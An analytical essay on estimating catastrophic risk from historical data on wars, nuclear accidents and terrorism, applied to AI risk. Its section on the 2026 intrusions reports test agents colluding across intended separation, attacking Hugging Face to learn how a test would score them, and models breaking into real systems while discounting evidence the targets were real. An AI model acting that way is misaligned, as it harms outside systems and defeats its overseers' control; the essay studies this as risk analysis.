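Halving the frequency of wars roughly halves the risk at every size. A steeper tail reduces the risk of larger wars more, making million-death wars about half as common but billion-death wars less than one-seventh as common. The maximum size of a war matters most for extinction, but nobody could detect a limit of 500 million deaths from the record until a war came close to it, because the limit has no effect on the number of million-death wars.

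If a new weapon made every war ten times as deadly, a war of any given size would become only 10^0.53, or 3.4, times as likely on this curve. In the tail, this is the same as having 3.4 times as many wars. Deadlier weapons would change an extrapolation by several orders of magnitude only if they also changed the exponent or the maximum.

### Deadlier weapons and the share of people killed

Weapons have changed more than almost anything else about war. *Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation* divides battles fought between 1620 and 1905 into four periods. Armies first fought in deep formations of pikemen and musketeers, then in thin lines of infantry with bayonets. The French Revolution brought mass citizen armies, and from the American Civil War onwards, industrial armies grew steadily in size and firepower.

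Weapons became far deadlier. A soldier with a musket fired two or three shots a minute, while a machine gun of the 1880s fired about 500. Napoleon's cannon threw solid shot about a kilometre, and by 1900 a field gun could fire 15 explosive shells a minute at targets several kilometres away. In March 1945, about 280 American bombers killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night. Five months later, one aircraft killed a similar number in Hiroshima with one atomic bomb. By 1954 the United States had tested a bomb about 1,000 times as powerful.

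The share of the world's population killed did not rise in the same way. The table uses the middle estimates of deaths and world population from *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*.

| Conflict | Years | Deaths | Share of world population | Average share per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms wars, China | 220–280 | 38 million | 19% | 0.3% |
| An Lushan rebellion, China | 755–763 | 13 million | 5.4% | 0.6% |
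| First World War | 1914–1918 | 15.4 million | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 73 million | 3.2% | 0.5% |

The two conflicts with the highest death fractions came before gunpowder weapons, but the old figures are unreliable. Historians long inferred the toll of the An Lushan rebellion from a fall in the number of people on Chinese tax registers. That fall may partly reflect a shortage of tax collectors after the fighting, and Cirillo and Taleb accept that the true toll could be ten times smaller. They also warn that historians often group separate conflicts under one name, which makes ancient wars look larger. Averaging deaths over the years of each conflict reduces that problem, and on that measure the Second World War is close to the An Lushan rebellion and ahead of the Three Kingdoms.

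One reason for the weak connection is that weapons caused only some of the deaths. Disease killed more American military personnel than the enemy did in every US war before the Second World War, according to research that Spagat and colleagues cite. So for most of the period, weapons could become many times deadlier while disease still caused most soldiers' deaths.

Clare nevertheless thinks the distribution shifted. He thinks the Second World War was so much larger than earlier wars because globalisation, machine guns and bombs had made larger wars possible, and that the distribution has probably shifted again since. A war across three or four continents could not have happened before the 20th century, but about a third of the Correlates of War data comes from before 1900. Clare accepts that wars may be independent of one another, but he therefore doubts that they are drawn from the same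 distribution. He expects Grilo's estimate to be too low because it ignores the change.

Grilo replies that death fractions show no clear trend since 1400. He suggests that people usually get better at preventing damage as they get better at causing it. Trade may also make wars less frequent, even if it makes them larger. He adds that the capacity for destruction can also fall. By one estimate, the area that nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since its peak in 1962.

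His reply is good evidence against a large, steady rise in ordinary war deaths, but it is weaker as an answer to Clare. The comparison between early and late centuries depends heavily on Grilo's correction for missing deaths, without which the worst years are those of the World Wars. More importantly, a trend in actual deaths cannot show whether the maximum possible death toll has changed. No two states have ever fought a war in which both used nuclear weapons, so the record would be the same whether such a war would kill ten million people or four billion. Even after falling 89% from its 1962 peak, destructive power is still far greater than it was in 1944, when nobody had a nuclear weapon.

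Cirillo and Taleb find no trend in violence, but they think the maximum possible death toll from a war has risen. They note that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a war in the Middle East could now spread everywhere. Yet their method applies the modern upper bound to every old death toll, as if Roman armies could in principle have killed everyone on Earth.

### Whether war changed after 1945

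The years since the Second World War are the best test of stationarity, because they combine new weapons, new institutions and fairly good records. In 2018 Clauset tested whether the relative peace of those years could be due to chance. He counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, an average of one every 6.2 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

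Clauset then simulated histories in which the chance that a war would be large never changed. He kept the years in which the 95 wars began but drew each war's size at random from the 95 recorded sizes. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and about 11% contained a burst like that of 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began. Clauset concluded that the data are consistent with an unchanging process, under which a war as deadly as the Second World War has a 43% chance of occurring in any century. The peace would have to last another century to be statistically significant, or only a few decades less if no large war at all began after 2003.

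The 62% figure is the chance of a lull somewhere in the whole period, and the chance of one after 1940 in particular is much smaller. Thirty-nine of the 95 wars began in 1940 or later, so if chance alone decided which wars became large, about ten of the 24 large wars should have begun in those years. Five or fewer would have begun then only about 2% of the time, or about 5% under Clauset's method of drawing sizes. Those percentages overstate the evidence for a change if 1940 was chosen because the peace began around then. But the end of the Second World War and the invention of nuclear weapons are reasons, apart from the data, to expect a change at about that time.

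Change-point studies try to solve this problem by estimating the date of a change from the data. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) analysed the same 95 wars with a method that models the full range of war sizes instead of only the largest wars. It found evidence of a change for the better, most likely in 1950, but the date is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Cunen and Hjort put the clearest change in 1965, according to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that the Korean War was the best guess but that 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War was also possible.

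*Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) allowed for any number of changes and included civil and colonial wars. The researchers first tested their methods on simulated wars. In simulations with no change, the more conservative of their two preferred methods still detected at least one change in about 44% of trials, and the other detected three or more in about 64%. They therefore put the most trust in dates that both methods identified. In the Correlates of War data, both identified a year just before the First World War and a year just after the Second. When the researchers divided deaths by world population, the two methods no longer agreed on those dates, and new candidates appeared in 1883 and 1994. Of these, they could confirm 1994 in a second dataset, also adjusted for population.

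Two changes, around 1910 and 1950, fit either a permanent shift toward peace or a temporary period of extreme violence between calmer ones. If the shift is permanent, the process that produced the World Wars no longer exists. If the violence was temporary, a forecast needs to include the chance of another such period, and two centuries of data contain only one example.

The clearest evidence of change is the drop in the frequency of wars after 1950, which Spagat and colleagues found in the Project Mars dataset. The drop also holds for wars above the median size. They argue that the Correlates of War dataset hides this decline because it leaves out much 19th-century violence. It lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, shows China at peace until 1884, and starts after the Napoleonic Wars. Their finding applies only to conventional wars, but they know of no purely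 unconventional war with enough battle deaths to rank among the ten largest.

It is much harder to establish whether the tail also changed. Of the 51 wars above Clauset's threshold, 34 began before 1945 and 17 after. If the exceedance exponent rose from 0.53 to 0.70 in 1945, the chance that a war above the threshold reaches a billion deaths fell by a factor of more than seven. A standard comparison of the two groups would detect that change only about one time in seven, so failing to find a change is almost no evidence that the tail stayed the same.

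Clauset finds the apparent stability mysterious, given how much population, technology and trade changed. He raises the possibility that Europe became more peaceful while Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia became less so, and the two trends cancelled out. In that case, the constant total would be a coincidence, and nothing would keep it constant in future.

World population grew about sixfold between 1823 and 2003, so the distributions of absolute death tolls and of death fractions (the share of world population killed) cannot both have stayed constant. If the distribution of death fractions had stayed constant, wars above any large absolute toll would have become about 2.6 times as common. If the distribution of absolute tolls stayed constant, as Clauset's model assumes, wars that kill a given fraction of the world population became rarer by the same factor. Clauset's result therefore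 does not support pooling death fractions across centuries.

### How nuclear arms could make war both rarer and worse

Nuclear weapons may have made great-power war less frequent but raised its maximum death toll. Spagat and colleagues trace the change in frequency mainly to the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, which came close to nuclear use. Each side tried to conquer the other's half of the country and failed, with terrible losses. According to historians they cite, many American officials had considered nuclear war winnable but then came to accept coexistence with the Soviet Union and China. The idea of deliberately limiting a war also took hold in those years. On this account, fear of the new weapons mattered, but leaders also needed a frightening war to learn restraint, which they could unlearn.

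A peaceful record can mislead if wars have become rarer but potentially much deadlier. Suppose that before nuclear weapons there was a 1% chance each year of a great-power war that killed 50 million people. Afterwards the chance falls to 0.2%, but one in five of those wars becomes a nuclear war that kills two billion. Wars are then five times rarer, but expected deaths rise from 500,000 to 880,000 a year, and the chance of a war that kills two billion people rises from zero to about 4% per century.

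The second world also has an 85% chance of passing 80 years without a great-power war, compared with 45% for the first. Someone who saw those 80 peaceful years would correctly conclude that war had probably become less frequent. But if they also concluded that the world had become safer, and projected deaths from the lower frequency and the old distribution of war sizes, their estimate would leave out the new danger of nuclear war. These numbers are invented, and if a smaller share of its wars were nuclear, the second world would have fewer expected deaths than the first. We cannot tell from the peace since 1945 which share is closer to the truth.

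Some military uses of AI could also make wars both rarer and larger. If AI made attacks more certain to fail, or made governments more afraid of an uncontrollable war, it could reduce the number of wars. If it also allowed a war to spread faster than leaders could stop it, the few that did occur could be much larger. A change in the number of wars would therefore not be enough to show whether the risk of catastrophe had risen or fallen.

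### Medicine that works until hospitals fail

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that better military medicine turned many battle deaths into injuries, so part of the apparent decline in war since 1945 is an illusion. Some wars may be missing from the Correlates of War dataset because doctors kept the toll below its threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. Spagat and colleagues accept that medicine had this effect but count it as part of the decline, because the effort to save soldiers' lives is a real change.

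Modern medicine depends on hospitals, transport and supplies that a sufficiently large war would destroy. It can therefore lower the toll of most wars while offering little protection in the largest. A curve fitted to recent wars would include the benefit of modern medicine, so extrapolating from it would assume the same benefit in disasters where little medicine remained.

Epidemics raise the same difficulty. Antibiotics cut the death rate from bubonic plague from roughly half of patients to roughly a tenth, so the Black Death is a poor guide to what plague could do today. But if every epidemic's toll were reduced fivefold, an epidemic of any given size would become only about 2.7 times rarer, assuming an exceedance exponent of about 0.62, the value Cirillo and Taleb found for epidemics. Doctors can already treat plague, but a new virus could spread for months before a vaccine existed, and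 air travel could carry it further in that time than medieval ships could. Medicine may therefore have prevented many mid-sized epidemics while doing less about the largest.

### Giving old data less weight

The simplest response to a changed process is to drop the data from before the change. For interstate wars, starting in 1945 leaves 17 wars above Clauset's threshold and excludes both World Wars. A less drastic method gives older events less weight. If the weight halves every 25 years, a forecaster in 2026 gives the Second World War about 9% of the weight of a war that starts today, and the First World War about 4%.

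Giving older wars less weight reduces the error from outdated events but increases the error from having few events. When all 51 large wars count equally, statistical uncertainty in the exponent gives a roughly 30-fold range for the chance that a war grows to a billion deaths. If a war's weight halves with every 25 years of age, the data are equivalent to about 20 wars, and the range widens to about 250-fold. Heavy tails make this loss of precision worse than it would be for rainfall, because much of the information about the tail comes from a few enormous wars, most of them old.

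The age of data is also a crude measure of its relevance. It is better to estimate the frequency of wars, the tail of their death tolls and the maximum toll separately. Recent decades contain enough wars to estimate how often they now start. Estimating the tail exponent requires a longer record, and there is some reason to think the exponent changes slowly. Clauset and colleagues could reproduce two centuries of interstate war sizes with a model of escalation built mainly from conflicts since 1946, although they had to increase the intensity of fighting to do so. The maximum has to be estimated from knowledge of weapons and of how people would survive their effects, because past tolls barely constrain it.

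Forecasters can also give the old and new processes each a probability and average the risk across them, as Clare did when he gave 65% credence to war having become less likely. Such averages fall less than people expect. In Clare's estimate, for example, the 35% chance that nothing had changed accounted for most of the total risk. Even strong evidence of change lowers the average only to the extent that it makes the more dangerous process less probable.

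The same logic applies if AI has made very large wars more likely. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance that it has made them ten times as likely should nearly double the estimate based on old data, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. The old data still matter, but about half of the estimated risk comes from the 10% chance that they are outdated.

### Calendar years or units of progress

Any base rate also needs a unit of exposure, and most of the estimates above use the year, as insurers do. This assumes that one year offers about as many chances for disaster as another. But if new inventions and larger economies create the danger, a decade of rapid growth should contain more risk than a century of slow growth.

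A rough comparison suggests that the frequency of war does not track economic growth. World output doubled about every 50 years between 1823 and 1913, and about every 20 years after 1945. If wars started at a constant rate per doubling of output, they should have become about two and a half times as frequent. Correlates of War lists 38 interstate wars in each of the periods 1823–1913 and 1946–2003, so wars were about 1.6 times as frequent in the second period. The true increase is probably smaller, because the dataset misses many 19th-century wars, and Project Mars shows a sharp fall in the frequency of war after 1950.

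Calendar time may be the wrong unit for measuring AI risk. If each major step in AI capability carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, one step a year means an annual risk of 1%, and two steps a year mean about 2%. The total risk over ten steps is 9.6% at either pace, but at the faster pace it accumulates in five years instead of ten. If the danger instead grows with the years a given kind of system is in use, for example because criminals repeatedly try to misuse it, moving quickly to safer systems could lower the total.

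The choice between measuring risk per year and per step of AI progress matters most if the pace of progress changes, for instance because AI takes over part of the research. If progress became twice as fast and each step kept the same risk, a yearly figure based on the earlier pace would be about half the true figure.

Forecasters who use yearly rates should therefore say what pace of progress they assume. Faster progress might also raise the risk of each step, since developers would have less time to test one system before building the next. In that case the risk would not be constant, whether measured per year or per step.

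### How an AI-driven shift would show up

Wars happen too rarely for data on their sizes to reveal a shift soon enough to be useful. On Clauset's curve, about 30% of the wars that pass any large toll become ten times as deadly. Suppose AI lowered the curve's exceedance exponent from 0.53 to 0.30. That share would rise to 50%, and a war that passed the curve's minimum size would be about 15 times as likely to kill a billion people. At the historical rate of wars, it would take almost 70 years to collect enough data for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

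Any effect of AI could be detected much sooner by looking at escalation within wars, because a single long war supplies several observations. Clauset and colleagues got about 1,500 year-to-year changes in deaths from only 321 conflicts between 1946 and 2008. If AI raised the yearly risk of a doubling in deaths from about 10% to 20%, about 70 year-to-year changes from wars in which it was used would usually be enough to detect the difference. Civil wars have produced more than 20 of these observations a year, so a few years of data might be enough if AI were widely used.

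Such a finding would require comparing similar wars with and without AI, or the same war before and after its introduction. Otherwise AI could look more dangerous than it is, because armies may use it most in wars that are already intensifying. Researchers would also have to check that better reporting had not created the increase. Annual figures could also miss the most important effect. If AI allowed a war to grow a hundredfold within a week, the first year's total would already include the escalation, and the war would appear to have started large. Weekly or monthly deaths would be more informative, but Clauset and colleagues lacked them for the wars they studied.

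A persistent rise in escalation, after those checks, would be good evidence that AI had made the tail of war deaths heavier. If only the number of deadly incidents rose, that would show a change in frequency, which might reflect wider use of AI. Evidence that AI had raised the maximum death toll would have to come from tests of what AI systems and the weapons they control can do. In 1954, physicists could use a test on a Pacific atoll to calculate what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, although the statistics of war deaths included none from hydrogen bombs.

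## Industrial and nuclear accidents as a guide to AI accidents

Industrial accidents seem a better guide to AI accidents than war records, because nobody intends the harm in either kind of accident. A company builds a powerful system, adds safeguards and expects it to be safe, but is sometimes wrong. Nuclear power is the most useful case because engineers published risk estimates before the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

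### The cost of nuclear accidents

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014 at nuclear plants and elsewhere in the fuel cycle. An event qualified if it killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of property damage. The data come from press reports, company filings and academic papers, because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no historical list of accidents.

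"Of Disasters and Dragon Kings" measures the severity of nuclear accidents in dollars, adding $6 million for each death to the cost of property damage, clean-up, evacuation, lost output and legal claims. A sodium leak at Tsuruga in Japan in 1995 killed nobody, yet it ranks third at $15.5 billion, the equivalent of about 2,600 deaths. A curve fitted to these figures is therefore a poor guide to death tolls.

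The yearly rate of nuclear accidents costing over $20 million fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl in 1986, and then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor, or about one accident a year worldwide. The distribution of costs also changed around 1980, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became much heavier, with an exceedance exponent of about 0.55, close to Clauset's figure for interstate wars.

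Wheatley and colleagues suggest that tighter control of a complex system often reduces small failures but leads to occasional huge ones. The evidence for this is weak. Their data included 44 large accidents from before 1980 and 59 from after, and better reporting of small accidents would lower the median even if safety had not improved. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, had found no significant change in the distribution of losses using an earlier list of 99 events.

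With an exponent this low, the average loss depends on the largest possible accident. If nothing can cost more than the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the average accident above the threshold costs $1.5 billion. If the maximum is a hundred times higher, the average is $20 billion. The forecasts also changed with the data. The 2015 version gave a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, while the 2017 version by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette gave 60 to 150 years. The combined cost of Chernobyl and Fukushima rose from $198 billion to the $425 billion reported by the University of Sussex.

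### Dragon kings

In Sornette's account, dragon kings (extremes too frequent to fit the rest of the distribution) usually arise because something amplifies an event once it passes a threshold. The best nuclear evidence for dragon kings comes from radiation releases. Among 15 accidents with sizeable measured releases, the four largest were Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. The smallest of these four releases was roughly 100 times larger than the fifth. A power law fitted to the smaller releases predicts about one that large among 15. Adding a separate group for the largest accidents improves the fit by a margin that chance would produce about 4% of the time.

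Four events is a small sample, and one of them, Three Mile Island, is doubtful. Sornette and colleagues left it out of their own count of large releases because little radioactive gas and iodine escaped. The evidence for dragon kings is also weaker in the cost data. However, Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*, later reported a similar runaway group among near misses.

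Dragon kings resemble the separate component that some writers propose for AI. In the nuclear case, researchers could look for that component because it had already produced several accidents. Physics also explains why releases jump in size and have an upper limit, since much of the volatile material can escape once the barriers around a reactor core fail, but no more than the core contained.

Sornette and colleagues explain the rest of the heavy tail with a cascade like the doubling model of war, but with safety barriers in place of rounds of fighting. If each failure has a 28% chance of breaching the next barrier, and each breach multiplies the damage by ten, the exceedance exponent is 0.55. Preventing initial failures makes accidents rarer but doesn't change the exponent. Halving the chance of a breach to 14% would make an accident one-eighth as likely to get through three more barriers.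 They conclude that the industry became better at preventing accidents but not much better at containing them. AI developers could also neglect containment if they judged safety only by the number of incidents.

### How the predictions of the 1970s turned out

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the risk of a meltdown from the ways a reactor's parts and operators could fail, rather than from statistics of past accidents. It listed possible failures of pumps, valves and operators, estimated the probability of each, and calculated the probability of every chain of failures that would end in a meltdown. At the time, commercial reactors of the relevant designs had run for only about 200 reactor-years, with no meltdowns. The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It also concluded that non-nuclear accidents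 and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear accidents to kill large numbers of people, counting only deaths soon after the event.

*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports about 15,000 reactor-years of experience and five damaged cores worldwide by 2018. Three of the cores were at Fukushima, so the five represent three independent accidents. The 1975 estimate implies 0.75 core melts over that period and a 4% chance of three or more accidents. But the 1975 study covered American water-cooled reactors, which had one meltdown in 4,300 reactor-years. The estimate implies a 19% chance of at least one meltdown in that time, so the American record alone does not refute it.

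The NRC later used near misses to estimate the rate of core damage between 1969 and 1979 at 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, about 46 times the study's figure. For American reactors since 1980, Wheatley and colleagues estimate about 1 per 17,000 reactor-years, close to what the study predicted. The study therefore probably far underestimated the risk from reactors of its own time, and was roughly right about reactors that operators had improved after Three Mile Island.

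An outside review had already found the study's margins of error "greatly understated", and the NRC (1979) accepted that finding. One reason was that the study could not quantify common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. Harold Lewis, who led the review, told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that his group had no reason to think the study's risk estimates were too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a defence of the study by Science Applications, Inc., argued that those estimates were probably 12 times too high, but it also found the study's error bars too narrow by a factor of 13.

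The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months after the NRC's statement. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns, and that both contributed to the accident. Fault analysis was good at finding weaknesses but gave poor estimates of total probability. The Union of Concerned Scientists later objected that such analyses assumed ageing did no damage and reactor vessels never failed.

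Statistics from past accidents have the opposite weakness, because they average over reactors that engineers have since changed. Rose and Sweeting (2016) calculated a rate of one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign of learning, while the near-miss data show a large improvement in the United States. Because there have been so few meltdowns, the estimated rate also depends on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three.

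Near-miss analysis combines the two approaches. Engineers estimate the chance that each near miss would have become a meltdown, then add up the chances. Ten near misses with a 1% chance each count as a tenth of a meltdown. In one near miss, the 2011 tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daini plant, near the one that melted down, but one of its four external power lines survived and the staff kept control. Including near misses provides far more data than using meltdowns alone, but the estimates still require a good model of what could have happened next. The NRC's models missed 30% of the significant near misses in the United States between 2000 and 2010.

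### What limited the death tolls

Death tolls are uncertain even for the most notorious industrial accidents.

| Accident | Estimated deaths | What escaped | People within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banqiao dam, China, 1975 | 26,000 to 240,000 | Several hundred million cubic metres of water, plus water from other dams | About 10 million in the flooded area |
| Bhopal pesticide plant, India, 1984 | 3,800 to more than 20,000 | About 40 tonnes of toxic gas | More than 500,000 |
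| Chernobyl reactor, Soviet Union, 1986 | About 30 within months; 4,000 to more than 90,000 eventually | Part of the radioactive material in one core | Much of Europe, mostly at low doses |

The low figure for Bhopal is the state government's count of confirmed deaths, while campaigners include people who died of their injuries years later. At Banqiao, the low figure covers deaths from the flood itself, and the high ones add deaths from famine and disease among the survivors. For Chernobyl, a UN-backed group forecast 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed, and Greenpeace forecast more than 90,000 across a much larger population. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about how many cancers very small doses of radiation cause.

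The harm in each case was limited by the amount of hazardous material or the number of people within reach. The tank at Bhopal emptied within hours and the wind diluted the gas. The water at Banqiao spread out and drained away. Chernobyl's fallout travelled furthest, but the dose fell with distance. If everyone exposed at Bhopal had died, the toll would have been about 0.01% of humanity, compared with about 0.25% if everyone in the area flooded at Banqiao had died. Killing 10% of people alive today would take more than 3,000 simultaneous disasters as deadly as the highest estimate for Banqiao.

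A power law fitted to such accidents should therefore be cut off well below the death toll of a catastrophe. An engineer can estimate this cut-off from the contents of a chemical tank and a map of the surrounding city, whereas no similar estimate is possible for wars. But the cut-off can be higher than a single tank, dam or reactor would suggest, because one event can cause several to fail. The typhoon that destroyed the Banqiao dam also caused about 60 other dams to fail, and one tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima.

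### Shared faults in AI systems

An AI system has no obvious equivalent of a storage tank, whose contents limit how many people a leak can kill. It would have to kill through things it controls or disrupts, such as hospitals, power grids, chemical plants or weapons. The number of deaths each of these could cause is limited, but copies of one model could be running in all of them.

Suppose 1,000 chemical plants each have a 0.1% chance of a deadly accident each year. If the accidents are independent, there is one a year on average, and the chance of all 1,000 plants having one in the same year is effectively zero. Then suppose a tenth of each plant's risk comes from a fault in an AI model they all use, which would cause accidents at every plant at once. The average is still one accident a year, but the chance of accidents at all 1,000 plants in the same year is now 1 in 10,000. Ten years of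 records would almost certainly contain only isolated accidents. A curve fitted to their sizes would miss the shared fault, much as the 1975 study missed common-cause failures.

Like nuclear plants, AI systems also have tightly connected parts. An agent's action in one program can set off others before anyone notices, and a failure can spread through a network well beyond the site where it began. It is harder to compare how the two industries learn from failures. American reactors became much safer after Three Mile Island, partly because the NRC required changes. Most of the world's reactors also belong to one generation, so experience accumulated. AI developers can correct a fault faster, but they also replace their systems within months. Evidence about one system may be a poor guide to the next, especially if capabilities jump, as Perrier's model allows.

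### The intrusions of 2026

Security tests in 2026 provided direct evidence of AI systems failing together. In July, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating with each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test would score them.

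The impossible tasks gave many agents the same reason to cheat, and contact between the agents spread the cheating. But most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched did not take part. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had six days on site and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts.

Copies of a model can also fail in the same way without any contact with each other. A tired reactor operator makes a mistake in one control room, but copies of a model may repeat a mistake wherever they meet the same situation. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a testing partner's misconfiguration had left them connected. In four of the seven test runs involved, the model independently attacked the same target. When Anthropic later recreated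 one incident in a simulation, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which suggests some learning, although behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to real systems.

Unlike a gas leak, an AI system can also keep looking for another way past a barrier. The Claude models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run, and Anthropic concluded that they tended to discount evidence that their targets were real and kept pursuing the task despite possible harm. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, at least one of 700 independent attempts will almost certainly get through. However, copies of one model tend to try similar things, so 700 copies may amount to far fewer independent attempts.

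None of these systems was trying to hurt people, and their activity had limits. The attack on Hugging Face subsided after many of the agents' runs ended, though METR does not know why so many stopped at once. An agent can act only while computers are running it, which limits the harm it can do, somewhat as the size of the tank limited the leak at Bhopal. That limit would be much weaker for a system that could copy itself to computers its developer did not control.

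### Near misses without a death toll

The intrusions caused no known deaths, so nobody can fit a death-toll curve to them. Estimating a tail exponent requires death tolls of different sizes. Researchers could use substitute data, as insurers do, and count agents, affected systems or costs, but the resulting curve would not describe deaths. The absence of deaths is also weak reassurance. If each of the five incidents had carried a 45% chance of killing someone, there would still have been a 5% chance that none did.

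Even the frequency of such incidents depends on what researchers count. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 runs. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity, which puts the rate at one per 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, largely because the wider search covered many tasks unrelated to security tests. As with Fukushima, it is also unclear whether to count the four runs that attacked the same target as one event or several.

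Studying near misses is more promising than fitting a curve to past death tolls, and AI developers have an advantage over nuclear engineers because they can rerun part of an incident. One of Anthropic's research models stopped attacking computer systems after identifying them as real. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the same run, it continued the attack in most cases, so the good outcome was partly luck. Developers can use such tests to estimate how often a model would go further. Estimating the risk to life would also require the probability that a continued intrusion kills people, which depends on what the affected systems control.

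Outsiders can make these estimates only if they learn what happened. Nuclear researchers eventually built *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database*, an open collection of 1,250 events with expert analysis of their causes. For the AI intrusions, most of the evidence belongs to the developers, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations with deeper access, which would examine which safeguards were active, what in a model's training caused the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse under different conditions.

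## Deliberate harm by adversaries who search for the worst outcome

Most death tolls in the historical record came from events that nobody intended, such as epidemics and earthquakes, or from wars that states fought for limited ends. Nobody at Bhopal or Chernobyl wanted a disaster, and the AI agents behind the intrusions of 2026 were not trying to hurt anyone. The record may understate the danger from an adversary who wants as many deaths as possible and can compare the options and pick the worst.

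*Nature plays with dice* compares ways to protect a set of sites on a limited budget against chance hazards and against adversaries. The best policy against chance hazards concentrates money on the priority sites where it does the most good. An adversary would look for the most vulnerable sites, so the best policy in that case spreads the money to reduce the possible damage there.

### One random draw against the worst of many

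Suppose an attacker has a list of n possible attacks that would each kill at least ten people, and the tolls are independent draws from a power law with an exceedance exponent of 1.38, a typical value for terrorism. An attacker who picks at random gets one draw, but one who knows which attack is deadliest gets the largest of the n draws. If one draw has a probability p of reaching some toll, the largest of n has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to n × p when that product is small.

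| Options the attacker can compare | Median toll | Chance of at least 1,000 deaths | Chance of at least 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a random draw) | 17 | 0.17% | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 100 | 370 | 16% | 1 in 79,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,300 | almost certain | 1 in 790 |

Choosing the deadliest of 100 options raises the median toll about 22-fold. With an exponent of 0.6, which is typical of wars, the median would rise about 1,300-fold, so choice matters more when the tail is heavier. But choice doesn't change the exponent far out in the tail. An attacker who picks the deadliest of 100 options is about as likely to cause one of the very largest tolls as a group of 100 attackers who each pick an option at random.

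The table exaggerates what AI could add, because the exponent of 1.38 comes from attacks whose targets and methods terrorists had already chosen. If attackers used to pick the worst of ten options and AI let them pick the worst of 100, the chance of an enormous toll would rise tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Attackers also misjudge their options, and the plan that looks deadliest is often the hardest to carry out.

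### Planning against detection

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, built a simple model of how planning time affects the severity of terrorist attacks. They assume that an attack's potential death toll grows exponentially with planning time, because improving a well-developed plan is easier than improving a rough one. But longer planning also gives the police more time to find the group and its members more time to die or give up, so in the model the chance that a plot survives falls exponentially.

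Call the growth rate of the toll g and the rate at which plots fail d, for detection. If the smallest attack has a size of 1, a plot reaches size x = e^(gt) after planning for a time t, so reaching size x takes ln(x)/g. The chance of surviving that long is

e^(−d × ln(x)/g) = x^(−d/g).

If groups set out on long plans as often as short ones, the attacks that go ahead follow a power law with an exceedance exponent of d/g and a density exponent of 1 + d/g. The doubling model of war works the same way. *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes* (Reed and Hughes, 2002) used this mechanism to explain the sizes of cities, incomes and computer files.

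The formula in the 2007 article swaps the two rates. The error is easy to miss because both versions give a density exponent of 2 when the rates are equal. It matters for AI because the printed formula implies that faster planning makes huge attacks rarer, whereas in the process the article describes, faster planning makes them more common.

Clauset and colleagues estimated a density exponent of 2.38 from 547 attacks that each killed at least 12 people. In the corrected model, this means that plots fail at 1.38 times the rate at which their tolls grow, and that a plot has about a 38% chance of surviving long enough to double its toll. The researchers had expected the two rates to be similar, with a slight advantage for states because they outlast terrorist groups. An exponent a little above 2 fits that expectation, but this is a weak test because nobody has measured either rate and the model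 can produce any exponent above 1.

Counting injuries as well as deaths, Clauset and colleagues found an exponent of 2.02 for attacks in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and 2.51 elsewhere. If rich states are better at detecting plots, the model predicts a higher exponent for them, not a lower one, unless attackers also gain more from planning there. Clauset and colleagues suggest that industrial technology makes severe attacks possible, or that groups reserve their most ambitious attacks for these countries for political reasons.

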